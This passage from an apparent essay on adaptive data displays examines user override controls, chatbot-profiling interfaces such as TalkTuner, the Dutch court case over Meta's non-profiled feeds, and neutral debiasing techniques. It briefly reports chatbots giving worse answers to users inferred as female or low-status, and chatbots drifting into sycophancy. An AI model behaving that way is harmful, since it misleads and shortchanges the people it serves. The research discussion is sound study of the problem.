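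Participants still wanted the controls. On a seven-point scale, they rated their wish to see the estimate at 6.11 and to change it at 6.00. Many used the controls to explore "what-if" settings, and nearly half found biased answers this way. One man who had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives got an eight-day one after he lowered his socioeconomic status setting. A woman who got better answers by setting her gender to male said it made her sad that the best settings didn't match her profile. She could see the problem by using the override, but she had to misdescribe herself to get the better answers.

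*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed interfaces similar to TalkTuner and found only three for ordinary users. Of these, only TalkTuner lets people change anything. It displays demographics, not beliefs, and its underlying model dates from 2023.

The other two show how a chatbot is likely to behave. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people who designed their own chatbots misjudged 11 of 15 personality traits. A display of the predicted traits raised their trust but didn't change how they revised their designs. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) updated the display after every message and included sycophancy among its six traits. In an experiment with 246 people, such displays improved participants' ability to predict and judge the chatbot's behaviour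 by 0.36 standard deviations and reduced their overconfidence. A reader could use a display like this to notice a chatbot becoming more agreeable, but she would have no control for stopping it.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called the Reflective Layer, which infers things a person never stated from her ChatGPT history and links each inference to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular users rated 215 inferences about themselves and judged 77% of them accurate. About 10% were both inaccurate and uncomfortable. In one case, the tool had treated a detail in a job advertisement as a fact about the person who pasted it into the chat.

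Participants wanted to correct such mistakes, but also to restrict the use of true inferences. They rated 23 of the 166 accurate inferences as not useful for the system to know. They were also much less comfortable with advertisers using an inference than with the chatbot's provider using it. A good correction control therefore needs an option for "true, but don't use it". The 77% figure rests on participants' own judgement, which is good evidence about their jobs or hobbies but would be poor evidence about their biases, since a biased visitor might sincerely reject an accurate claim that she overlooks improvements.

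Huang and colleagues also imagine a more ambitious tool, the Latent Mirror, which nobody has built yet. A user might ask why her assistant keeps suggesting low-sodium recipes, and learn that it has inferred a chronic illness from a symptom she mentioned once. She could then suppress the inference and compare the answers with and without it.

### Who would use the off switch?

Even a well-designed override may fail the people it is supposed to help. The argument has three premises:

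1. A reader who needs correction is likely to reject it.
2. A reader whom the system wrongly judges biased may not know that there is anything to reject.
3. The system may treat an override as further evidence of bias.

If all three are true, biased readers lose the help, unbiased readers stay misled, and the system rates anyone who objects less favorably than if she had kept quiet.

The bias blind spot supports the premise that biased readers reject correction. *Guardrail Selection in Line Charts to Contextualize Persuasive Visualizations* (Nadib, Kogan and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that measures against misleading charts work only on viewers who are already sceptical and who trust the measure. But this argument is a reading of earlier research and doesn't establish how often biased readers would switch off a display like the corrector. Some people know that they dwell on bad news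 and might welcome the help.

There is more direct evidence that people can miss tailoring altogether. One TalkTuner participant had never imagined that a chatbot might model its users. *Annie, Are You Okay?* recommends giving people control over personalisation, but many of the investors in its study might not have used that control, since tailoring made them feel more influenced without detectably changing their ratings of the AI.

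The detector in the earlier example flagged 400 visitors, of whom 160 were biased and 240 were not. Suppose the city adds an off switch, and half of the biased visitors use it but only one in ten of the others do. Then 80 biased visitors go back to undercounting improvements, while 24 unbiased visitors stop seeing a misleading page. The switch therefore raises the average error among flagged visitors from 8.8 points to 11.0.

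Of the 104 visitors who used the switch, 80 (77%) were biased, compared with 40% of everyone the system flagged. If biased readers do reject correction more often, it is correct to treat an override as evidence of bias. But the other 24 visitors were unbiased and objected to a real mistake, and their overrides strengthen the statistical case for repeating it.

The result changes if biased and unbiased visitors use the switch equally often. If 30% of each group used it, the average error would fall from 8.8 points to 8.0, and using the switch would not indicate whether a visitor was biased. With this detector, the switch improves accuracy as long as unbiased visitors use it at least 71% as often as biased ones. With a better detector, one where 80% of flagged visitors were biased, unbiased visitors would have to use the switch more than four times as often as biased ones for it to improve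 accuracy. An off switch therefore improves accuracy most when the system is unreliable, and can reduce it when the system works well.

Apart from any effect on accuracy, an override lets a visitor decide for herself how to read the page, even if she switches off the corrector and stays wrong. Critics of epistemic paternalism want her to have that choice. They have more reason to worry about a visitor who ends up unbiased but never learns that she could have refused the correction.

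### Making it easier to refuse

A side-by-side view lets a wrongly flagged visitor notice the tailoring even if she didn't suspect it. A biased visitor can look at both pages without first admitting her bias. Some TalkTuner users changed their settings just to find out what other people would be told, so curiosity may bring in readers who wouldn't respond to a warning. But a doubter can still trust whichever page fits her opinion, and comparing two maps could easily take longer than a twenty-second visit.

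The city could also make the standard page the default and offer the tailored one as an option. Visitors who do nothing would then be safe from a wrong guess, but the biased ones among them would get no help. Which default is better depends on the detector. The one in the example did more harm than good, so the standard page is the better default until the city has evidence of a better detector.

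The third reply is a rule that the system must never infer a visitor's bias from an override. The system may lose real evidence this way, but without the rule, refusing the tailoring would give it another reason to tailor. People also use these controls for reasons unrelated to bias. The TalkTuner user who set his socioeconomic status to low was testing the chatbot, and a system that recorded the setting as a fact about him would have been wrong.

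Engineers would have to apply the rule to the engagement optimiser as well as the bias score, because the optimiser will learn from clicks on the off switch unless they exclude those clicks from its data. The city could still count total overrides to check whether its detector annoys people. It could also use a visitor's corrected prior, since she corrected it for that purpose, as long as it doesn't treat the correction as a sign of denial.

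### Switching off in practice

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one way of ranking content that doesn't rely on profiling. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main criteria their recommender systems use to rank content. If they offer several ways of ranking it, users must be able to choose between them at any time, with a control that is easy to reach from where the ranked content appears.

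These articles don't give users the right to correct the platform's estimate of them, choose the platform's aim or compare two feeds. They cover only services that distribute other people's content, so they wouldn't apply to a city that publishes its own figures. Even a feed without profiling can favour some accounts. A chronological feed, for example, favours accounts that post often.

A Dutch case shows that a platform can offer an override that barely works. In September 2025 the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over Facebook and Instagram. Fabbri explains in *Ineffective by design* (2026) that users could choose a feed without profiling, but the apps returned them to the profiled feed when they moved to another section or reopened the app. On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Meta had breached Articles 27 and 38. It found that making people choose repeatedly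 leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy.

The court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice persist and the option easier to find, with a penalty of €100,000 a day up to €5 million. Meta replied that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. The appeal court then suspended enforcement until the end of the year, so the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October, which had made the case especially urgent, took place under the old design. Meta introduced the changes for Dutch users on 6 January 2026.

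By the appeal hearing, Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding that it broke the law, though it still planned to contest the finding in full proceedings. On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Judgment* (2026) upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. The changes had still not reached about 4% of users, which the court called a significant number of people.

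The court rejected one of Bits of Freedom's arguments, that a small "v" beside the words "For You" was too obscure a way to reach the other feed on Instagram's iPhone app. It thought users would recognise an ordinary drop-down menu. The group also complained that people who chose the feed without profiling lost useful functions, but the court didn't rule on that because the group had made no claim about it. Losing functions matters for any override, since a visitor may keep a tailored page she dislikes if the standard one has no search box.

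Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will examine whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (August 2026) reported that Meta now seemed to comply with all the orders, although the two sides still disagreed about whether it had done so in time. The group had found compliance hard to check because Meta introduced the changes in stages and showed different designs to different users. When testers saw an unexpected screen, they couldn't tell whether it was an experiment, a bug or a breach of the order. Anyone auditing an override on a belief-adaptive display would have the same problem.

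There seems to be no public figure for how many people use feeds without profiling. In August 2025 the European Commission invited bids for research on topics including how often users switch to them, and Fabbri ends an article of July 2026 by asking whether people will use such controls at all. A low figure would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that users like the profiled feed, don't know about the alternative, or gave up after choosing it several times. Comparing Dutch users before and after January 2026 would help separate the last explanation from the others.

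### Displays that need no estimate of the reader

A page that treats everyone alike largely avoids the override dilemma because it makes no guesses about visitors for them to accept or reject. Researchers have tested at least three ways for such a page to reduce errors.

Designers can ask readers what they expect before showing them the data. In *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery*, participants who stated their expectations first made 21% more correct inferences and 12% fewer false discoveries than those who didn't. Some of the scatterplots they saw misrepresented the true relationship by chance, for example between programmers' income and free time. Highlighting evidence against participants' beliefs, or showing how uncertain the sample was, did not significantly improve the results further.

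This method collects a belief, but the page doesn't have to store it or adapt to it. A possible limit is that the true relationships in the study were based on what 40 other people commonly believed, so participants who consulted their prior usually had a sensible one. The result is good evidence that stating a belief protects people from misleading samples, but weaker evidence that it helps someone whose belief is wrong.

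Another method slows the reader down. In *Mitigating Confirmation Bias through Hand-Drawing Videos* (Lin, Xiong and Zhang, 2026), 87 students spent at least 90 seconds studying either a finished bar chart or a silent video of a hand drawing it. One chart showed whether a skin cream helped a rash, and another whether a handgun ban reduced crime. The students also answered questions about two harder charts without videos.

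Overall, 51% of answers were correct in the video group and 44% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. On the charts about guns and vaccines, where students were likely to have opinions, the video group had about twice the odds of answering correctly, with an estimated 59% of answers correct instead of 45%. The video made no detectable difference on the neutral charts. If this pattern is real, showing everyone the same video would help mainly where beliefs get in the way, without any need to estimate who holds them. But the difference in the video's effect between the two types of chart was not statistically significant (p = 0.084), so a larger study is needed to test it. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the hand from that of revealing the chart gradually.

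The third method adds context to a selectively chosen chart. Nadib and colleagues call these additions guardrails. They showed 487 people charts of one company's share price or one country's COVID-19 infections, with captions describing it as one of the best. Each was actually slightly worse than average. Some charts also had five grey lines for comparison. Participants estimated where the company or country ranked on a scale from 0 to 100, and the lines reduced the average error by 5.3 points for countries and 3.25 for companies.

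The lines also raised trust in the charts by about half a point on a seven-point scale, even though the captions were still misleading. An advocate could therefore add a few comparison lines to make a slanted chart look more honest. Readers may be right to trust such a chart more, since it contains more information, but trust rose about as much when the researchers picked the lines at random.

The choice of lines mattered more for accuracy. Lines that represented the whole range of companies or countries worked well. Lines for similar companies or countries, such as a country's neighbours, did not reliably help, and in the COVID-19 charts they left people less accurate than no lines at all. A country can look good beside its neighbours when the whole region has done badly. Yet when participants chose the chart they considered most useful, they picked the one with similar countries or companies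 about as often as the one that showed the whole range.

On the dashboard, a parent who looks up the street outside her child's school might well ask to compare it with streets near other schools. She would probably judge the speed limit more accurately if the page compared that street with a selection drawn from all 40 streets, including some of the 14 where injuries rose.
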